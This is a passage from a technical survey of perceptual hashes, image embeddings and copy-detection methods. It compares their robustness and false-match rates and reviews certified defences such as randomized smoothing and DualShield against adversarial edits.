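They treat the 96 bits as independent, but PCA only removes correlation between the sums. Suppose two sums are both 1 for four images and both −1 for four others. For a ninth image they are 2 and −2, and for a tenth they are −2 and 2. Their correlation is zero, yet their signs agree for eight of the ten images.

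ViTHash, from *Exploring Human Perception-Aligned Perceptual Hashing* (De Geest, De Smet and colleagues), uses a CLIP embedding itself as the hash. It keeps all 768 numbers, at 16 bits each, and compares images by cosine similarity. ViTHash is still a perceptual hash as *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines the term, because that definition allows a hash to be either a binary code or an embedding and counts two images as a match if their similarity reaches a threshold.

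### How many bits may differ

Suppose an edit flips each of 96 bits independently with a probability of 1%. The whole code stays the same with probability 0.99⁹⁶, or 38%. If the program accepts up to 8 differing bits, the probability of a match is

Σₖ C(96, k) · 0.01ᵏ · 0.99⁹⁶⁻ᵏ,

where k runs from 0 to 8 and C(96, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 96 bits. Fewer than one edited copy in a million would then be missed.

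The cost is a higher risk of false matches, but for random codes that risk is still tiny. Two random 96-bit codes differ in at most 8 places with probability

Σₖ C(96, k) / 2⁹⁶ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁸.

In a collection of a million images, which has 500 billion pairs, the chance of any false match would be about one in a million.

Tolerance also avoids a logical problem with exact keys. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (Gusev and Xu, 2020) illustrates the problem with a picture of a cat that gradually turns into a picture of a dog, with each step nearly identical to the one before. An exact key must either change between two nearly identical pictures or be the same for the cat and the dog. If keys match when they differ by no more than a set number of bits, each picture can match the next without the cat matching the dog.

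#### Correlated bits

Real codes are less varied than random ones. If NeuralHash's bits were independent, the share of bits that differ between two unrelated images would have a standard deviation of √(0.25/96) = 0.051. McKeown and Buchanan measured 0.060 on about 50 million pairs of Flickr photographs, which is the spread expected from about 69 independent bits. With 69 bits and the same proportional limit, the chance of a false match would be about 2 in 10¹⁴, roughly 10,000 times higher than with 96.

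Even the estimate of 69 independent bits may be too optimistic, because the closest pair in the sample differed in only 5 of 96 bits, which would be practically impossible with 69 independent bits. But McKeown and Buchanan had removed only exact duplicate files, so the pair may have been two nearly identical photographs. Either way, the false-match rate has to be measured on real images.

The same percentage limit also gives very different false match rates for different hashes. If the distances follow a bell curve with the measured mean and spread, about one unrelated pair in 2,000 falls below 30% for NeuralHash, compared with fewer than one in a billion for PDQ. In a collection of a million images, a NeuralHash query with a 30% limit would return about 500 false matches.

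#### Searching with a tolerance

A program that accepts nearby codes cannot simply look up one exact value. One solution is to cut each 96-bit code into nine pieces of 10 or 11 bits. If two codes differ in at most 8 bits, at least one of the nine pieces must be identical. The program looks up each piece separately and counts the differing bits only for the images it finds. With a million evenly distributed codes, it checks about 6,000 candidates.

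### Results under ordinary edits

McKeown and Buchanan applied seven edits to 250,000 Flickr photographs and compared each copy with its original. The table gives the average percentage of bits that changed.

| Edit | pHash | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality 30 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Enlarged to 150% | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Windows thumbnail, 96 pixels | 2.5 | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| Visible logo and text in a corner | 12.3 | 10.3 | 5.5 |
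| 5% cropped from each side | 16.9 | 32.6 | 6.1 |
| Black border, 30 pixels | 26.6 | 39.5 | 7.6 |
| Mirrored | 49.0 | 49.8 | 28.2 |

Matching PDQ hashes requires tolerating some changed bits, even after easy edits. Recompression changed less than 1% of the bits on average, but only 23% of the recompressed copies kept exactly the same hash. Only 1.6% did after enlargement. Some images also change much more than the average. Recompression changed a third of the NeuralHash bits for at least one photograph.

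Borders cause a second problem, because adding the same border to different pictures makes their codes more similar. The average distance between unrelated pictures fell from 49% to 43% for pHash but hardly changed for NeuralHash. Trimming plain borders before hashing would help with both problems.

Struppek and colleagues tested NeuralHash on all 1,281,167 ImageNet training images. Moderate JPEG compression altered about 2% of the hash bits. Changing the saturation altered 1% to 2%, and changing the hue altered 10% to 15%. Doubling the contrast altered about 37%, but lowering it had almost no effect.

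Geometric edits changed more bits. Rotating the image by 1°, which most people wouldn't notice, changed more than 5% of the bits, and rotating it by 32° changed more than 30%. Shifting it by 32 pixels horizontally and vertically changed about 11%, which is more than 8 bits on average. Struppek and colleagues filled the empty areas with black, so the new edges may cause part of the effect. Flipping the image horizontally changed 29% of the bits, close to McKeown and Buchanan's result.

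*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) tested PDQ, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and a newer version of NeuralHash on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. Each cell gives the percentage of images whose hash changed in more than 10% of its bits, followed by the percentage whose hash changed in more than 30%.

| Edit | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
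|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, random quality | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Resizing, random scale | 99, 0 | 27, 0 | 22, 0 |
| Vignette filter | 100, 94 | 88, 44 | 96, 57 |
| Rotation, random angle | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 96 |

Madden and colleagues focus on the 30% limit and conclude that all three hashes are robust to compression and resizing. That limit suits their study of whether an attacker can escape detection, but it is too loose for searching a large collection with NeuralHash. At a 10% limit, more than a fifth of resized images no longer match their originals under either PDQ or NeuralHash.

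#### ViTHash and DINOHash

De Geest and colleagues tested ViTHash on 100,000 images from DISC21, a dataset Meta created for a copy-detection competition. Half of the originals were in the search database. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of true matches found, and has a maximum of 1.

| Edit | pHash, 256 bits | PDQ | ViTHash |
|---|---|---|---|
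| Blur, radius 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| JPEG quality 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Shrunk to half size | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Colour changed by 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Mirrored | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Rotated 15° and cropped | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Rotated 90° | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

ViTHash scores lower on the easy edits partly because it matches different pictures of similar things, which De Geest and colleagues consider closer to human perception. They also collected 100 pairs of similar photographs taken separately, such as two views of one scene, and found that ViTHash could distinguish these pairs from unrelated images while pHash could not. Matching similar photographs helps an investigator looking for related material, but it is a fault in a key that should identify one particular photograph.

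The embeddings also take more space. In an earlier test with 50,000 images, reported by De Geest, De Smet and colleagues in *Perceptual Hashing Using Pretrained Vision Transformers*, the embeddings took up 86.6 megabytes and the pHash hashes 0.78. Comparing a query with the whole database took 0.2 seconds with the embeddings and 0.01 with pHash.

Singhi and colleagues tested DINOHash more harshly on a million AI-generated images from DiffusionDB. They cropped 20% from each side, which leaves 36% of the area, and saved the result at JPEG quality 30. They then changed the brightness or contrast, or applied a blur or a median filter. DINOHash kept more bits than NeuralHash, and they report an average gain of 12% over earlier hashes and watermarks. But they had fine-tuned DINOHash on DiffusionDB images, which may have given it an advantage. They also calculated the false-match rates with a formula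 that assumes the bits are independent, so the actual rates could be much higher.

### Copy detection and provenance records

Copy detection means finding the original of an edited image in a large collection. Unlike a classifier, a copy detector should distinguish between two photographs of the same dog. Networks for this task learn from edited copies and often from different images that are easy to confuse.

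*Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (Lu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of detector on DISC21, which has a million reference images. A descriptor computes an embedding for each image separately, so a program can store the embeddings and search them quickly. A matcher examines two images together and decides whether one is a copy of the other. The paper's training method records where each pixel goes during editing and teaches the network to link patches that contain the same pixels.

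The descriptor found 68.4% of the copies at a threshold where 90% of reported matches were correct. The matcher found 83.9%, but it would have to run a million times to compare one query with every reference image. It therefore makes sense to select a few candidates with a descriptor and run the matcher only on those.

A copy detector also has to recognise when a query has no original in the collection. This is the case for most DISC21 queries, according to *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026), and the 90% figure uses one threshold for all queries. A test in which every query has an original would not measure false matches for queries without one.

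Gusev and Xu describe a three-stage system that Pinterest used on 8 billion images. The first stage turned embeddings into bits, grouped the bits into search terms, and retrieved images that shared terms with the query. Smaller groups found more true matches but slowed the search. In the second stage, a small neural network used the differing bits to classify each pair as near-duplicate or not. The third stage clustered the near-duplicates.

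#### Recovering a missing record

C2PA is a standard for attaching a signed record of origin and edits to an image. Re-encoding the image, taking a screenshot of it or uploading it can remove or invalidate the record, so the standard lets a program look up the record using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint computed from the image, such as a perceptual hash or an embedding. A false match is serious because it attaches another image's record to the picture.

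In October 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues published a test of 21 image fingerprints on a registry of up to 98,985 images. They set each threshold so that one in 10 million comparisons between unrelated images would be a false match. The best copy detectors found 75.5% of the edited images. DINOv2, which was not specially trained for copy detection, found 65.0% and was the best method whose licence allows commercial use.

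If p is the false-match rate per comparison and a registry holds N images, an unregistered picture gets at least one false match with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

assuming that the comparisons are independent. With p = 10⁻⁷, this is about 1% for 100,000 images, 10% for a million and 63% for 10 million. A threshold that works in a small trial may therefore be useless for a large service.

Most false matches in the benchmark came from near-copies in a product catalogue. Checking whether details in the two images lined up geometrically did not improve detection when the limit on false matches stayed the same. Whether two almost identical product photographs should share a record depends on what the record is meant to identify, so no fingerprint can be used to determine it.

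Fingerprints and watermarks can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed the ISCC codes of 62.0% of images so much that they no longer matched the originals. ISCC is an open standard whose image code resembles pHash. The registry should therefore store the fingerprint of the watermarked version.

### Labels, embeddings and hashes side by side

| | Label | Five leading classes | Embedding | Perceptual hash of 64 to 256 bits |
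|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match rule | Same class | Enough classes in common | Similarity above a threshold | Few enough differing bits |
| Robustness | Often survives mirroring and mild edits, but a flip loses the original | Lower places change easily; allowing one different class helps | Depends on training; copy detectors do best | pHash and PDQ: excellent for compression, poor for crops and mirroring; NeuralHash: better for small crops and borders |
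| Discrimination | Poor: at most 1,000 groups | Better, but related classes appear together | Good after copy-detection training; CLIP also matches similar scenes | Good at a strict limit, except for near-copies |
| Storage for a million images | 1.25 MB | 6.25 MB | About 1.5 GB for 768 16-bit numbers | 8 to 32 MB |
| Search | Direct lookup | Lookup by class, then a count | Nearest-neighbour search | Lookup by pieces, then a bit count |

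Labels have an advantage over perceptual hashes under mirroring, which changed only 1.1% of ViT-Base's labels in the 100-class test by Vatsal and colleagues. But a label can't distinguish the original image from others in its class.

A list of five classes can have some tolerance too. If the program accepts lists that share at least four classes, an image's list still matches when its fifth and sixth classes swap places. Two random lists would match about 6 times in 10 billion. Real lists would match far more often because their classes are correlated.

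pHash or PDQ is a sensible choice for finding recompressed and resized copies because both are small and accurate. A copy-detection embedding takes more storage, but it is worth using to find crops, screenshots and rotated copies.

### Testing a method on your own collection

The following procedure adapts the design that Kazempourradi and colleagues used, and it works for all four kinds of key.

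1. Decide what counts as the same image. Write rules for burst photographs, product variants and repeated templates before looking at any matches.
2. Divide the originals into a registered group and two unregistered groups, one for setting the threshold and one for the final test. Keep known near-copies in the same group, but also test a set of them separately.
3. Make edited copies of the registered images, using the checklist for choosing transformations above. Include mirrored, cropped and bordered copies if users are likely to make them.
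4. Choose an acceptable false-match rate and say whether it applies to each comparison or each query. Comparing 10,000 unregistered images with 100,000 registered ones gives a billion comparisons, so a rate of 10⁻⁷ allows 100 false matches.
5. Set the threshold on the first unregistered group. A label has no threshold, so record how many registered images share each query's label instead.
6. Freeze the threshold and search for the edited copies and the second unregistered group. Count a copy as found only if its own original is among the accepted matches, and report the results for each edit separately. Also record how often the original ranks first.
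7. Look at the false matches. If most are near-copies, a longer code may not help, and the rules from step 1 may need to change.
8. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling the original images, not the edited copies.
9. Measure storage and search time on the intended hardware, and check that the codes agree across machines. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that differences in colour conversion between two types of processor changed the bits that their watermark detectors read.
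10. Repeat the false-match test as the collection grows, since every added image is another chance for a query to match the wrong one.

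## Guarantees against deliberate changes

Testing with random edits estimates how often a label changes by accident, but it is a poor guide to how well the label withstands a deliberate attack, because an attacker needs to find only one edit that works. Researchers have used barely visible changes to alter classifier labels and deep perceptual hashes, and to force hash collisions. Some defences make such changes harder to find, and others come with a proof that none exists within a stated limit.

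### Why random tests miss the dangerous changes

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an image lies 0.4 from a flat boundary beyond which its label changes. Over the 150,528 values of a 224-pixel colour image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, or about 25 grey levels out of 255, has a length of about 39. But only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary determines whether the label changes, and that part has a standard deviation of 0.10, so the noise crosses the boundary about once in 32,000 tries.

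A change slightly longer than 0.4 that points straight at the decision boundary always crosses it. Such a change alters each value by about a quarter of a grey level if it is spread evenly over the image.

Worst-case tests of shifts and rotations, like tests against known attacks, cover only the changes tested. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that the label stays the same under every change in a stated set.

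### A majority vote over noisy copies

Random smoothing can certify any classifier. The program adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that no change to the image shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB is the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of such numbers are below 1.28.

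With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Changing the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The most damaging case is a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. The share of copies with the original label then falls from pA to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ),

which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). With two classes, pB is 1 − pA, so this limit equals R. For the flat boundary in the earlier example, noise of 0.10 gives a radius of exactly 0.4, the true distance. Nobody can derive a larger radius from pA and pB alone, because some classifier with the same probabilities would change its label just outside R.

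A radius of 0.64 is small for a photograph. It allows each value in a 224 × 224 pixel colour image to change by 0.42 grey levels if the change is spread evenly. Raising every value by one grey level, which nobody would notice, is a change of length 1.52. A one-pixel shift that typically changes values by 10 grey levels has a length of about 15. The certificate covers neither of these changes, although it would cover a change of 16 grey levels to any 100 values.

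More noise can give a larger radius, but it also hides more of the picture. In 2019, the best smoothed ImageNet classifier for a radius of 0.5 was certified and correct on 49% of images, and labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly. For the best classifier at a radius of 2, these figures were 19% and 57%. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 32.7% at a radius of 1.5.

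The program can't calculate pA exactly, so it estimates a lower limit from a sample of noisy copies. This leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong, and the estimate can take thousands of classifier runs per image. The certificate also applies only to the majority vote, so a single run of the original classifier on the image is no safer than before.

#### Certifying an embedding

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the embeddings of noisy copies instead of counting their labels. Let s be the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the noisy copies and that of the original. After any change of length d, the averaged embedding has a cosine similarity with the original embedding of at least

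2Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + s)/2) − d/σ) − 1.

If s is 0.9, σ is 0.5 and d is 0.25, the similarity is at least 0.75.

For CLIP with σ = 0.5, Xia and colleagues could guarantee a similarity above 0.5 for only 2.6% of images after changes of length 0.25. Adding two small trained networks, one that removes noise from the image and one that corrects the embedding, raised the share to 94.3%, but only 0.8% of images had the same guarantee at length 0.75. The test images came from the 50 ImageNet classes used to train the added networks, so the gain may be smaller for other images.

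A similarity of 0.5 is also too low to protect a zero-shot label. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with the text for its label and 0.25 with the text for a rival, and the two texts have a similarity of 0.70 with each other. By Xia and colleagues' formula, the label is safe only if the embedding's similarity with the original stays above

√(1 − (0.30 − 0.25)² / (2 × (1 − 0.70))) = 0.998.

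### Certifying rotation, scaling and brightness

Ordinary edits change many pixels at once, so it makes more sense to limit the strength of the edit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's theorem holds for any function, including one whose input is the strength of an edit. Suppose a program adds a random brightness offset with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels to each copy, and 90% of the copies get the same label. The formula then certifies that label against any brightness offset below 25.6 grey levels. Measured across all pixels, such an offset can have a length of 39, about 60 times the radius of 0.64.

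Two brightness offsets add up to a single offset, as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white. Rotating a photograph by 5° and then by 3°, however, interpolates the pixels twice and may cut off corners, so the result differs slightly from a single 8° rotation. A certificate for rotation has to allow for that difference.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) adds the noise to the numbers that an image generator turns into a picture. This can certify a label against geometric changes, but only those the generator can make.

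#### Bounding the network's output

The other approach calculates a range that must contain every output the network can produce from a given range of inputs, without using random samples. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which an input between −1 and 2 passes through three layers that multiply it by 2, 3 and 4, with ReLUs in between. The first layer gives a range of −2 to 4, which the ReLU cuts to 0 to 4. The next two layers widen it to 0 to 12 and then 0 to 48. For a classifier, the label is certified if its lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest possible score.

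Separate ranges for each pixel ignore that pixels change together. If two pixels both brighten by the same amount, between 0 and 0.1, their difference doesn't change, but separate ranges would allow it to change by up to 0.1 either way. A tighter method bounds each pixel's value below and above by two straight lines as the strength of the edit varies. For brightness the two lines coincide, because an offset changes every pixel by the same amount.

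As an image rotates, its pixel values follow curves. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) fit straight-line bounds to these curves at a sample of angles, then move the bounds outwards by the most that a pixel's value could stray between those angles. They divide the range of angles into small pieces and certify each one. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 30°, they certified 86% of images using 6° pieces and 98% using 1° pieces.

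The table shows results from their method, Super-DeepG, published in April 2026. The scaling and shearing ranges are presumably percentages.

| Images | Edit | Correct without edits (%) | Correct and certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Rotation, ±30° | 98 | 98 |
| Handwritten digits | Shift, ±1 pixel | 99 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation, ±10° | 74 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling, ±1 | 79 | 75 |
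| CIFAR-10 | Shearing, ±2 | 72 | 69 |
| TinyImageNet, ordinary training | Rotation, ±5° | – | 18 |
| TinyImageNet, training for certification | Rotation, ±5° | 26 | 13 |

On CIFAR-10, the method certified 88% of the correctly labelled images against rotation, taking 1.9 seconds per image. An earlier method reached the same result in about 40 minutes. The rates come from only 100 images each, except in the last row.

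These certificates have no sampling error, and they apply to individual images, whereas the crop-selection bound for shifts is an average. However, they cover only small networks and tiny images, such as TinyImageNet's, which are 64 pixels wide. They also assume bilinear interpolation, so a certificate may not hold if someone rotates the image with software that uses another method.

### DualShield

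Sun and colleagues applied random smoothing to perceptual hashes in August 2026. Their defence, DualShield, needs no retraining of the hash and has two parts:

1. Before a platform publishes an image, it adjusts the pixels so that edited copies will match more reliably. It stores the adjusted version as the reference.
2. When someone uploads a picture, the platform adds noise to both the picture and the reference, compares their hashes, and repeats this thousands of times. The majority decides whether they match.

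The tests covered eight hashes, with 300 pairs of images for each. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the hash and the defence in full. In a black-box attack, the attacker can submit images and see how closely they match. The last two columns show how often the hash missed a copy after the mildest versions of seven ordinary edits, such as cropping and compression. SSCD is a copy-detection network. All figures are percentages.

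| Hash | White-box success, before | After | Black-box success, before | After | Ordinary edits missed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 100.0 | 20.6 | 35.2 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| DINOHash | 100.0 | 14.0 | 15.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| SSCD | 100.0 | 3.3 | 73.1 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 23.6 |
| Average of all eight | 98.6 | 11.8 | 20.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 6.0 |

The "before" columns show how little random tests reveal about deliberate changes. The unprotected hashes missed fewer than 1% of ordinary edits, but nearly every white-box attack on them succeeded.

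Both parts of the defence matter. Smoothing alone reduced the success rate of white-box attacks only to 43.8% and that of black-box attacks to 18.0%. With both parts, the white-box success rate was 0.09% for the smallest attacks and 30.8% for the largest, which changed pixel values by about 50 grey levels on average and visibly damaged the pictures.

Protection against attacks made some hashes worse at recognizing ordinary altered copies. With DualShield, SSCD missed 79% of copies cropped to 90% of their width and height. The adjustment made to images before publication can also be visible. For DINOHash, the average SSIM between the original and adjusted images was 0.70, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge visible differences in texture, although they call the adjustment imperceptible. A platform can't adjust images that other people have already published.

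#### What the certificate covers

DualShield's certified radius is about 0.3. A change of that size, spread evenly over one of the 512-pixel images in these tests, alters each value by less than a tenth of a grey level. The smallest attacks were more than 130 times as large, so the guarantee does not cover them and their low success rates are only test results.

Seven of the eight hashes had the same average radius, 0.2993, because this is the largest radius the sampling can certify. Even if all 5,000 noisy comparisons agree, the lower limit for pA is 0.9986 at an error risk of 0.1%, which gives a radius of 0.2993 with noise of 0.10. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this maximum only to 0.364.

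The certificate covers small pixel changes to the uploaded picture, but not crops, rotations or changes in brightness and contrast, which usually change the pixels far more. It also applies only to a comparison with one known reference. If a platform first uses the ordinary hash to shortlist candidates, an attack on that step could keep the right reference off the list.

### Training a hash to resist attacks

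Adversarial training looks for the most damaging small change to each training image and trains the network to ignore it. Singhi and colleagues first trained DINOHash to give an image and its attacked copy the same hash, but the network learned to give every image the same hash. They then trained it to give the attacked copy the hash that DINOHash had given the clean image before adversarial training. This kept the hashes of different images different.

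DINOHash scored 62.0% and NeuralHash 0.1% against an attack that could change each value by up to 4 grey levels. With changes of up to 8 levels, they scored 64.8% and 0.0%. Singhi and colleagues don't say what the percentages measure. If they are shares of matching bits, 62.0% means that about 36 of the 96 bits changed, too many for a match. The attack probably didn't find the most damaging changes, because DINOHash scored higher at 8 levels even though an attacker allowed 8 levels can still use any change of up to 4.

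Singhi and colleagues also argue that hashes are harder to attack than classifiers, because an attacker has to change many outputs instead of one. They found that longer hashes resisted attacks better. But Sun and colleagues count two hashes as a match only if at most 20% of their bits differ, so an attacker can avoid a match by changing 20 of DINOHash's 96 bits. Without DualShield, their white-box attacks on DINOHash always succeeded. They probably attacked the released model, which *DINOHash* describes as adversarially trained, but their attacks were larger than those used to train it.

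Adversarial training has worked better in some other systems. *ARIA* (2022), which matches edited images to their originals, found 85.1% of the originals under attack, compared with 0.0% for an earlier system. Without an attack, *ARIA* found 91.6% and the earlier system 80.1%. Croce and colleagues report that their retrained CLIP embeddings also kept image search accurate under attack. None of these results guarantees accuracy under a stronger attack.

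### Keeping a key and keeping it unique

A proof that an image keeps its key doesn't show that other images can't get the same key. For a hash h with a match limit t, the first guarantee is that

distance(h(x + δ), h(x)) ≤ t

for every change δ within a stated limit. The second is that

distance(h(z), h(x)) > t

for every different image z. A hash that gives every image the same code satisfies only the first.

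No short code can satisfy the second guarantee for all images. A 96-bit hash has 2⁹⁶ possible values, but there are 2^1,204,224 possible 224×224-pixel colour images, so many images must share a code. SHA-256 has collisions for the same reason, and its security depends on nobody being able to find them. A perceptual hash can't easily offer the same protection, because it has to give similar images similar codes.

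Yang and colleagues therefore certify a narrower claim. For each test image, they calculate a region that contains every input whose hash could match that image's, and check whether the regions of different test images overlap. For changes of up to 8 grey levels per value, CertPHash certified that 100% of images would keep a matching hash and that 95% would avoid collisions. The corresponding figures for ordinary adversarial training were 0.01% and 0%. The images were at most 64 pixels wide, and the collision check covered only pictures in the test set, so the guarantee does not cover someone who starts from a different picture.

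Sun and colleagues' tests include a case of the first guarantee without the second. With DualShield's protection, C-PDQ, a version of CertPHash that imitates PDQ, resisted every attack. But with or without DualShield, it also matched all 2,000 pairs of different images in the collision test. Yang and colleagues report that CertPHash separates edited copies from different images well, with an average AUROC of 0.98. Both results can be right because AUROC depends only on the order of the distances. If copies differ from their originals in 2% of their bits and different images differ from each other in 10%, the AUROC is 1, but a limit of 20% counts every pair as a match.

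For most of the other hashes, Sun and colleagues found almost no collisions among random pairs. Testing random pairs gives no more assurance against deliberate collisions than testing random edits gives against deliberate evasion. Their formula could also certify that a particular upload won't match a particular reference after a small change, but an attacker can upload a different picture.

A certified label offers only the first guarantee, since photographs of other tabbies get the label "tabby" without any attack.
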